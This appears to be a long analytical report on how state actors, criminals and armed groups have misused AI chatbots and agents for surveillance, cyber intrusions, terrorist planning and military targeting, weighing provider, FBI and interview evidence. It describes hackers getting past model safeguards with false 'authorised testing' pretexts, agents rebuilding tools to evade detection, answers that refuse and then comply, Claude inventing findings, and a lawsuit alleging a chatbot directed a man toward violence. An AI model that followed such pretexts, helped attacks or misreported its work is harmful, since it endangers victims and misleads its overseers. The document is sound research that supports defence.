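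It is less clear who chose the individual accounts. One of the Iranian units ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets that produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic writes in its summary that the unit selected the accounts, but in the case description that the analysis named them. Both could be true if an officer went through the results and kept 39. If the unit took the top of a ranking, the software made the selection, and it may have been ordinary network software that counts who replies to whom.

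The student's list of ten citizens raises the same difficulty. Anthropic says the student identified the ten, but also says Claude's guidance named them and assigned each a form of control. The student may have supplied a report about ten people and asked what to do with them, or Claude may have picked them from a longer text. Axios says the Chinese government used Claude to score the sensitivity of posts and then pick targets for control, but in Anthropic's case descriptions these steps belong to different operations. A probable government contractor had Claude score articles, and the student produced the list.

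In Syria, the operator sent the messages, but Claude's scores probably influenced which people the operator approached. Lakana 360 goes further, because it can flag a person no officer has thought about. Claude wrote the software but never sees the people it flags. The software selects them using rules that the consultant and Claude put into the code, and an officer may see only the names those rules produce.

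Someone on a list of 39 is in much more danger than one of the thousands of people whose posts went into the analysis. Compiling the shortlist is therefore a large part of choosing the target, even if an official approves each name afterwards. None of the published accounts shows how carefully anyone reviewed the names. But in every case, someone had first asked for targets of a certain kind, and Claude didn't begin to pursue a person on its own initiative.

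### What provider reports cannot show

The cases can't show how common AI surveillance is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or novel and acknowledges that they aren't typical. In a separate study, it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year, but it has published no similar count for surveillance. OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, but that total covers many kinds of misuse.

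Providers also find some users more easily than others. One person in the religious affairs operation disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, and the operators' templates were full of official vocabulary. The contractor pursuing Marta Lind might leave no such clues. State bodies may make up a large share of the published cases partly because their paperwork is easy to recognise.

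Even an identified user may do most of their work outside the provider's platform. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. In the Syrian case, the messages came from separate infrastructure and the results probably went to a case officer, so Anthropic saw mainly the middle of the operation. Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe influence operations once they go live, and must rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happens next.

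Operators' own descriptions of their results are unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation whose members asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all of their other claims, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports in an Iranian operation appeared to inflate its effectiveness through misleading calculations. A provider can therefore accurately quote a false document. The Iranian unit's claim to have profiled 6,388 people may be correct, but an office that has to justify its budget has a reason to exaggerate.

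Outsiders can't check most of this, because they don't have the conversations. They can investigate the websites and account names that providers publish, which may confirm that an operation existed but not show what the AI contributed. The S2T case has better outside support than most. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The product's features closely match what Anthropic saw, which makes it more plausible that the firm was developing such a platform, though the brochure doesn't prove that every feature works.

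Experts quoted in the press are often assessing the provider's report rather than adding separate evidence. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that OpenAI's February report "clearly demonstrates" China's use of AI in information operations, according to Klawans in *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents*. His expertise makes OpenAI's account more credible, but his remark doesn't confirm what the user typed.

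The parties named have added little. China's foreign ministry said that it was not aware of Anthropic's report and that it opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. S2T and Iran's mission to the United Nations had not answered requests for comment when the article appeared. Their silence isn't an admission, so the public record still consists mostly of Anthropic's account.

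Anthropic has high confidence that the two Iranian units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, medium confidence that the operator who monitored news for Chinese officials was a contractor, and low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor. News summaries tend to omit these confidence levels. The evidence is strongest for what users asked and what the model returned, because the provider can read both directly. The provider has to infer who employs a user from language, locations and technical traces.

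The companies also have interests in what they report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic's report also accuses seven Chinese laboratories of covertly extracting Claude's capabilities to train their own models. Some of these laboratories compete with Anthropic for customers. OpenAI connects its reports to its policy of promoting "democratic AI" against authoritarian uses. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes, among other things, a campaign that blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if the public associates that complaint with foreign manipulation, although it acknowledged that the campaign attracted little or no authentic engagement.

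These interests could affect which cases the companies publish and how they describe them. A report on misuse wouldn't include surveillance by a government whose use the provider permits. A dramatic case can also advertise how capable a model is. Anthropic writes that Claude replaced a team of analysts but doesn't compare Claude's output with what a team produced before, so the claim doesn't measure uplift.

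Some of the findings, though, are embarrassing to Anthropic, which published them. Anthropic admits that Claude helped with much of this work, sometimes after first refusing, and that its ban left Mali's platform running. A company trying only to promote its product would have little reason to include those details.

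## Cyber intrusions in which AI gathered information and directed steps

Evidence about AI in computer intrusions comes from AI providers, security firms, the FBI and hackers' own exposed servers. Since August 2025, investigators have described hackers using AI for more and more of the work, from programming and advice to running parts of intrusions.

Hackers usually look for victims and weaknesses (reconnaissance), break in (initial access), move from the first computer to others on the same network (lateral movement) and copy the data they want (exfiltration). Criminals may then demand money. A claim that AI "ran" an attack can refer to one of these stages or all of them.

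### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a cybercriminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions containing a false story about authorised security testing, his preferred methods and rules for prioritising targets. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, collected passwords during live break-ins and altered tools that security software had blocked. According to Anthropic, it also decided which data to take. It then read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin. Elsewhere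 in the report, Anthropic says that some demands exceeded $500,000.

Claude also wrote "profit plans" that listed ways to make money from each theft, by blackmailing the organisation, selling the data, or extorting the individuals whose details were in it. In an example that Anthropic simulated for the report, the plan for extorting individuals is to threaten the organisation's major donors. The criminal could therefore target people they had never heard of until a model found their names in a stolen file.

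The criminal did not need any particular victim, so his scans for vulnerable organisations and his own priority rules largely determined whom he attacked. Claude then directed much of the work. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid, so it is unclear whether Claude's demands were well judged.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic said only a few of these attempts succeeded.

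*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, explains how the group connected Claude Code to publicly available security-testing tools so that Claude could carry out commands as well as suggest them. Claude linked reconnaissance, break-ins, lateral movement and exfiltration into one operation, and decided what to do next and which data to collect.

Anthropic claimed that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Paul, Weiss describes this as 80 to 90% of "the operation", which is a broader claim because tactical work excludes the most important decisions. In its original report, Anthropic put human involvement at four to six decision points per campaign. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack and the use of stolen passwords, and decided how much data to take. If a campaign involved 2,000 actions and five approvals,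 the AI could perform more than 99% of the actions while people could still stop the campaign at each approval.

The same report acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which reduced the labour they saved. A failed login exposes an invented password, but an exaggerated claim about a document's importance is harder to detect, and a spy agency might act on it.

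Some outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have been in their networks. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Beaumont's criticism is stronger, because nobody outside Anthropic could test the account without such traces. Tentler's has become less convincing as other companies have reported hackers using agents in similar ways.

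Guru and colleagues have since described the group's setup and counted the techniques it used, but their information also comes from Anthropic. The claim that Claude carried out long sequences of steps is credible, since the company could read them in its logs. There is much less evidence for the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on how Anthropic divided the work into units.

### A Russian operation that rebuilt its tools

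Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail about a Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, and includes indicators of compromise. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The main targets were Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic staff, along with makers of military drones and their suppliers.

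AI helped the actor choose whom to attack. It examined organisations' email and remote-access systems and collected public information, which the actor turned into target lists for phishing. Other AI workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who responded. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks, though Anthropic says it did this "under the actor's direction". Afterwards, the actor used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

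Anthropic's most novel finding is that the actor used some agents to check whether security software had detected its tools, and others to modify and rebuild any detected tool until the software no longer flagged it. Defenders have long relied on forcing hackers to spend time and money replacing tools that stop working. Anthropic argues that AI reverses this burden, and says that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round detections faster than defenders can create them. It does not report how long either side takes.

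The operators stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. They also set the purpose of the operation, and Anthropic writes that, in its cyber cases in general, humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The AI's target lists therefore probably added specific names to a choice that people had already made. For example, an officer could decide to target Ukraine's drone suppliers before knowing which companies they are or who reads their email.

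Some of the hacking also served to locate people. The actor broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and combined guest records from hotel management systems with data from guests' devices to select further targets. A hotel booking shows which building a named person is due to stay in and on which nights, which is much more precise than a location guessed from a photograph. Microsoft's July 2026 report on the Wi-Fi method supports that part of the account. Anthropic doesn't make clear how much of the hotel work AI did.

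The actor obtained mail records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance.

In the same report, Anthropic describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who broke into a software provider to reach its customers. In about 34 hours, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering more than 40 corporate customers, and Anthropic writes that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". Speed mattered more to them than to the spies because they did not need to stay hidden for months.

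### What Google found over nine months

Google is a useful comparison because it sees misuse of its Gemini models and investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, reported productivity gains but no breakthrough. Google found a tool advertised as having autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used such capabilities in real attacks.

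Anthropic had announced GTG-1002 three months earlier. The two companies may have seen different hackers, since GTG-1002 used Claude and Google mainly sees how people use Gemini. Google's finding shows that this kind of attack was not yet common enough for every AI company to see it.

Google found state hackers using AI to profile targets, and in one case it traced the work from research to attack. A group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards sent phishing emails to all of those accounts. Another group, Temp.HEX, used AI to compile detailed information on individuals, including some in Pakistan. Google didn't see the group attack those people, but the group's next campaign included similar targets in Pakistan. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person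 to engage.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported more active uses. It says a suspected Chinese actor used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents retained what they learned about the targets' systems, switched between scanning tools based on their own reasoning and checked whether apparent weaknesses were real. Google describes reconnaissance and testing but no successful break-in. In a separate case, someone asked a model to identify the exact computer a high-value target used and to find photographs of the person using it.

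The same edition reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believes hackers developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed the second step of a login, so the hackers still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model had helped, partly because the code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it discovered the flaw. Google also argues that language models are unusually good at finding this kind of logical error.

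The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google's discovery may have stopped them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with its use. Anthropic's September report credits two Chinese undergraduates with more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in one month, so some of those may not be usable either.

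*Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in September Google still had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use, but that Mandiant had investigated a case that came close. An intruder who had already broken into a company's cloud systems set up several agents there, which managed scanning for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose. The intruder planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and collected thousands of passwords and other credentials belonging to third parties.

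### The stages that exploit_agent covered

Google announced in November that hackers had crossed this threshold for part of an attack. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the evidence came from an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The method works because the update reveals the flaw and many organisations take time to install updates.

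The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing web shells. Web shells are programs that let hackers control a web server remotely, and one script removed those that rival hackers had installed. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the victims' data suggested the hackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

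Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that AI ran the attack "end-to-end" with no human involvement at any stage, but the Google passage he quotes claims full automation only of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst, described the same limits, saying that the hackers had automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access.

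Lateral movement and data theft come after that. The scripts on the server show that the operator was prepared for some of this later work, but they do not show that a model decided when or how to use them. A person also set up the system, which a configuration file called a "pilot". However, exploit_agent did not require human approval between reconnaissance and attack, as GTG-1002's operators had.

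It is unclear how often its exploits work. Otto reports that after the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them non-functional and probably written by AI. Google also has a commercial interest in the finding. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the finding and, in the next paragraph, promotes Google's AI security product.

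### ARTEX, an attack framework anyone can download

The operators of GTG-1002 built their own system, but hackers can now download ARTEX, an open-source framework that directs several AI agents through an intrusion. Its developer says he intended it for authorised security testing. He released it in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after widespread abuse, but copies still circulate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

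On 13 November the FBI warned that a variety of hackers had used ARTEX since at least August. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes an excerpt in which the bureau says the hackers automated phases "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration". Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours. The FBI doesn't say how typical those intrusions were or how long the same hackers would have taken without ARTEX.

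ARTEX has no language model of its own but can connect to many. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable and cheap and showed no safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. The extortionist of August 2025 and GTG-1002 had made similar claims to Claude.

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* collects results from several campaigns. The table adds a conflicting figure for Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that the security firm CrowdStrike tracks.

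| Campaign | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised, or about 140 according to The Vanguard USA |
| South Korean banks | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean criminal group | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly using ARTEX |

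Infosecurity Magazine reports that the hackers in the ConnectWise case gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments. But the FBI statement in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers to "attempted authentication", which means that the hackers tried to sign in. The 162 compromises found by the security firm Huntress are about 7% of those attempts, though the true share may be higher because Huntress's figure is a minimum. For Vapor Panda, the two accounts imply success rates of roughly 4% and 70%. The accounts may define a compromise differently, so neither rate reliably measures how well ARTEX works.

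Amazon collected more direct evidence with decoy computers, which exist only to attract hackers. Between 3 October and 5 November, the decoys recorded agents searching for keys to commercial AI models. The hackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, and that it couldn't verify the agents' reported successes on other systems. As GTG-1002 shows, an agent's log may record a success that never happened.

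Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained similar logs by accident. An attacker's agent had started a file server that exposed the agent's working directory, so the researchers could read its session records and configuration files. The agent used a DeepSeek model to look for weaknesses, download public exploit code and try it against targets. The records independently confirm that hackers let agents carry out these steps on real targets, because they come from the attacker's own system and not from a model provider.

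### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't representative even of all the accounts banned for hacking. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

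| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help writing and disguising malware, and only 54 used Claude to move through a network. The figure of 54 may understate the use of AI inside networks, because some hackers probably switched to other models for that stage and Anthropic may have banned others before they reached it. The classification may also exaggerate some live activity. A request for malware that copies files could count as collecting data even if the user never broke into anything.

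The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact, so an account with no known victim can still score highly. Anthropic says the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, although the company acknowledges better detection may have contributed.

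Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques (0.27). Each factor accounts for only about 7 or 8% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, meaning how a user gets the model to link the stages of an attack, distinguishes the most dangerous users better than skill does.

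A plausible reason is that a skilled programmer who asks Claude for one piece of malware still has to carry out the rest of the attack, while a less skilled person with a good framework can let an agent respond to whatever it finds. The framework can also attack many organisations at once without further work from its owner.

But the statistical evidence for the claim is thin. The catalogue has no category for orchestration, so the team couldn't count how many of the 832 accounts used it, and the argument relies heavily on GTG-1002. The score also includes the model's contribution, so attackers who hand more work to the model tend to score higher by definition. The team removed technical skill from the score before testing whether the two were correlated, but couldn't do the same for orchestration. The strongest marker it could measure was lateral movement. The 54 accounts that used Claude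 for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

### Which stages hackers have automated

The evidence differs more between stages of an intrusion than between companies. The table compares what investigators have seen in real operations with what they have not yet established.

| Stage | What investigators have seen | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weak systems and building target lists | Agents doing this in several unrelated operations | How many of the findings are correct |
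| Writing exploits and breaking in | exploit_agent doing both without human approval | How often the exploits work |
| Lateral movement | Claude doing this for GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 | How closely people directed it |
| Stealing and sorting data | Claude doing this in all three main Anthropic cases | Whether it selected the most valuable data |
| Replacing detected tools | Agents doing this for GTG-20006 | Whether they can stay ahead of defenders |
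| The whole intrusion, with no human decisions | No well-documented case | Whether anyone has done it |

The use of AI for reconnaissance is the best supported, because Google, Amazon and Unit 42 all observed it independently of Anthropic. Evidence for the later stages comes mainly from Anthropic and, in less detail, from the FBI. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a model can complete every step of an intrusion on a simulated network that has no defenders, but no real case shows that an agent did the same against a company that was trying to stop it.

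Hackers have also mostly used AI to automate familiar methods. Google observes in its November report that the intrusions still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that their speed and scale have increased. Nobody has measured this increase, but the times of three, six and 34 hours suggest that defenders now have less time to respond, particularly if an attack begins at night.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an advantage in long, targeted operations. But the contractor pursuing Marta Lind might get into her newspaper's network through a neglected system. The FBI warns that ARTEX is particularly good at finding old services, supplier portals and staff tools that get less attention than an organisation's main systems.

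## Court records, interviews and press reports on violence and military targeting

Investigators of hacking can examine the logs and servers that hackers leave behind, but evidence about AI in physical violence comes mostly from phones seized by police, people who have left armed groups, and unnamed officials who speak to reporters. A seized chat can show a suspect's questions and the model's answers. A defector can describe how an organisation worked, though only from memory. An unnamed official may be the only source on a secret operation, and outsiders can't check the account.

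### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, studied people who used chatbots to prepare attacks in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova. The paper analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI played a part in the preparation, and counts at least eleven since the beginning of 2025. It excludes the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

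Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". That phrase could cover anything from asking when a school opens to asking how to get a weapon, and the details are still secret.

ICCT's count includes only cases where somebody discovered both the plot and the use of AI. It has no comparison group of plots in which nobody used a chatbot, so it can't show whether AI makes attacks more likely or more deadly. It is also hard to tell how fast the practice is growing. In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, knew of only one case in which someone had discussed planning an attack with a chatbot, according to LADbible's Nair. Hall said the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". ICCT's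 count makes that harder to believe, but some of the increase in recorded cases may have come from police starting to look for chatbot conversations.

Another organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, keeps a wider tally. Ingram, who used to lead the State Department's office for countering violent extremism, reports in *The handler was the app* that it lists more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. The death count doesn't show how many of those people would have lived if the attacker had never used a chatbot.

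### What the chatbots added

An attacker might ask a chatbot to help choose a target, pick a time, research weapons or write a manifesto. The chatbot's help could matter far more for some of these tasks than for others.

Most attackers probably choose the target themselves, because the grievance comes first. Jaswant Singh Chail, the man in Hall's one known case, went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing the attempt with a chatbot. It was common knowledge that the Queen lived at Windsor, so he didn't need a chatbot to find that out. The chatbot could offer conversation, which a search engine can't, but its effect on his resolve is much harder to establish than where he learned a fact.

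In September 2025 Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, drove armed to a storage facility near Miami's airport and waited for a truck. His father's lawsuit against Google alleges that its Gemini chatbot had sent Gavalas to intercept the truck, which he believed was carrying a robot body for Gemini, and to destroy the vehicle and anyone who saw it. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself three days later. Google says that Gemini is built not to encourage violence, and that it told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

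If the complaint is accurate, the chatbot chose the target, which didn't exist. That would be the highest degree of autonomy, and an ordinary search could not produce anything like it. But the complaint gives only one side's account of the conversations, and Ingram stresses that the case is still unproven.

The timing of an attack usually depends on published information, such as the date of a concert, which a chatbot can find faster but can also get wrong, as one did in GAO's test. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used smart glasses to scout the location beforehand, according to Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorist innovation. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a report that counts this attack among three high-profile incidents involving AI, because the glasses had AI features.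 The glasses are not evidence that a model planned anything, since a hidden camera would have recorded the same streets.

The same report includes the case of a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas later that day. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but the man was a serving special forces soldier and was unlikely to have depended on a chatbot for his knowledge.

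A chatbot could plausibly help most with weapons research, because it can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to what the person already has. Investigators could test this by entering a suspect's questions into a search engine. Prosecutors have little reason to run this test, because they have to prove what the suspect intended and did, not whether he could have managed without the chatbot.

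Writing a manifesto is the task that a model can most easily do from beginning to end, and it contributes least to the violence, though it may bring the attack more attention afterwards. A model-drafted manifesto also gives investigators weaker evidence of what the attacker believed, because some of the reasoning may not be his.

### A test against ordinary web search

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 AI models with requests based on real terrorist cases. The test produced 2,339 graded answers, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. The models fully refused 57% of the time. The German broadcaster DW reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, and that graders judged this help to go beyond what a normal web search would easily find.

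Assuming that none of the full refusals contained anything usable, about three-quarters of the other answers did. Some of these began with a refusal but then supplied the material, a pattern found in 15% of all answers. Two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The organisation calls its finding "meaningful uplift", but it graded the models' answers and didn't measure what anyone achieved with them. An answer can be more convenient than ten web pages and still not help someone who can't obtain the materials or follow the instructions. The averages could also understate the risk, because they combine safer and less safe models, and an attacker can choose the least safe one. Each request was a single question in English, and Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, considers the results a lower bound.

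### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from *God has helped us, and so will AI* (July 2026), a study by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. The study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They came from both of the movement's rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and the group known as JAS.

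HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises interviews about this training. Interviewees said that from 2023 onwards, foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to ISWAP's camps and taught selected commanders to use chatbots. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and helped with accounts and paid subscriptions. Former JAS members said their faction had also received training, through different contacts.

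Both factions then set up special units to query the models. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they passed their questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who entered them into a chatbot and sent back the answer. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the units had five to 20 people. One former JAS commander described a unit of 23 in a solar-powered room, according to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*.

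The units asked how to use captured weapons, improve explosives, arm drones, plan raids and keep operations secret. They also asked the models to review attacks that had failed. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* quotes a former ISWAP commander who listed surveillance, including efforts to understand the enemy better, among the three main uses. Boko Haram mostly wanted advice on weapons and tactics, and the published accounts describe little work on finding particular people.

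In nearly all of these accounts the AI only advises, but in one it comes closer to directing events. A former member said that a fighter wore a camera on his chest during a battle and sent pictures back to base. A commander there uploaded them to ChatGPT, asked it to analyse the situation and relayed new orders to the front. The commander still gave the orders, but with men under fire he can't have had much time to question the analysis.

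### What the interviews can establish

Juelich told journalists that she had been working on the group for almost a decade and that it still took "a lot of trust building" to get people to talk, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Such access is rare, but the sample isn't representative, because the interviewees had all left the group and were willing to describe it to a foreign researcher. Some may have exaggerated to seem important, and others may have played down their own actions. The factions restricted access to the tools, so some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard from the men in the AI unit.

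Premium Times reviewed the 93-page study and found that nobody could independently verify many of its central claims, which Juelich acknowledges. She had no seized laptops, account records or chat logs. The best support is that former members of two enemy factions, which learned from different trainers, agree with each other. Their agreement makes it quite credible that the training and the AI units were real, but it gives much less support to a story that only one man told, such as the one about the camera.

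The interviews provide their weakest evidence on whether AI made the group more dangerous. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60, and said that the group learned "with the help of AI" that 20 could sometimes be enough. Many commanders would have learned the same lesson from losing 60 men. Juelich doesn't claim to have measured how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or that any attack would have been impossible without it. ASIS International nevertheless concludes that her findings indicate uplift. The findings show that former members believed there was uplift, but those members had nothing to compare it with.

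In the best-known account, many fighters died acting on a chatbot's advice. Nigerian troops had dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle attacks. An ISWAP commander had seen a motorcycle jump in a film and asked a chatbot how his men could do the same. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those 26 were all the men who tried, more than two-thirds of them died. Another former commander told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI gives accuracy instead, but this group still needed a lot of trial and error. A lone attacker who died in training could not have tried again. According to Ingram, the riders eventually took a base this way.

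Most of the use the interviewees described dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then. Former members said refusals were a manageable obstacle because trained users could rephrase a request, try a different model or change accounts. Juelich didn't test whether these methods still work, but the tests by GAO and Tech Against Terrorism suggest that they often would.

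### Why most violence stays simple

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* gives reasons to expect less change than the interviews suggest. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, largely because they are dependable. Most groups are short of money and skilled people, and experimenting with new technology takes time and exposes them to informers. A group that already has rifles therefore has to decide whether anything new is worth the risk.

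This argument applies best to complicated systems, such as autonomous drones. Broekaret and Clarke draw on political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. A chatbot subscription fits this description, and a group can keep its rifles and ask a chatbot how to use them better. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI is therefore less likely to lead to new kinds of attack than to act as a "force multiplier" for existing ones.

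Some former Boko Haram members said the group had considered weapons capable of causing mass casualties. But its use of AI has remained conventional, and chemical or biological weapons would require materials and laboratory skills that a chatbot can't supply.

### How a military system turns data into a list of targets

An army has far more information to give a model than any insurgent does. The main American system for using it is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Defense Department. According to the Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and other intelligence in a single display for commanders and planners. Another Palantir product inside Maven, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, lets them ask questions about this data in ordinary language and get answers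 from a language model.

Suppose a satellite image shows trucks beside a warehouse, a sensor picks up military radio signals there, and an old report lists the building as an arms depot. None of these is enough alone. The system puts all three on one map, and an analyst asks the language model what is known about the site. The model summarises the evidence and may suggest adding the warehouse to a list of possible targets. Officers then decide whether it is a military target, whether civilians are nearby and whether to attack.

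The officers rely on the summary, so if it leaves out that the report is five years old, they may approve a strike on a warehouse that now stores grain. They could check the original report, but the system saves time mainly because they don't have to do that for every site.

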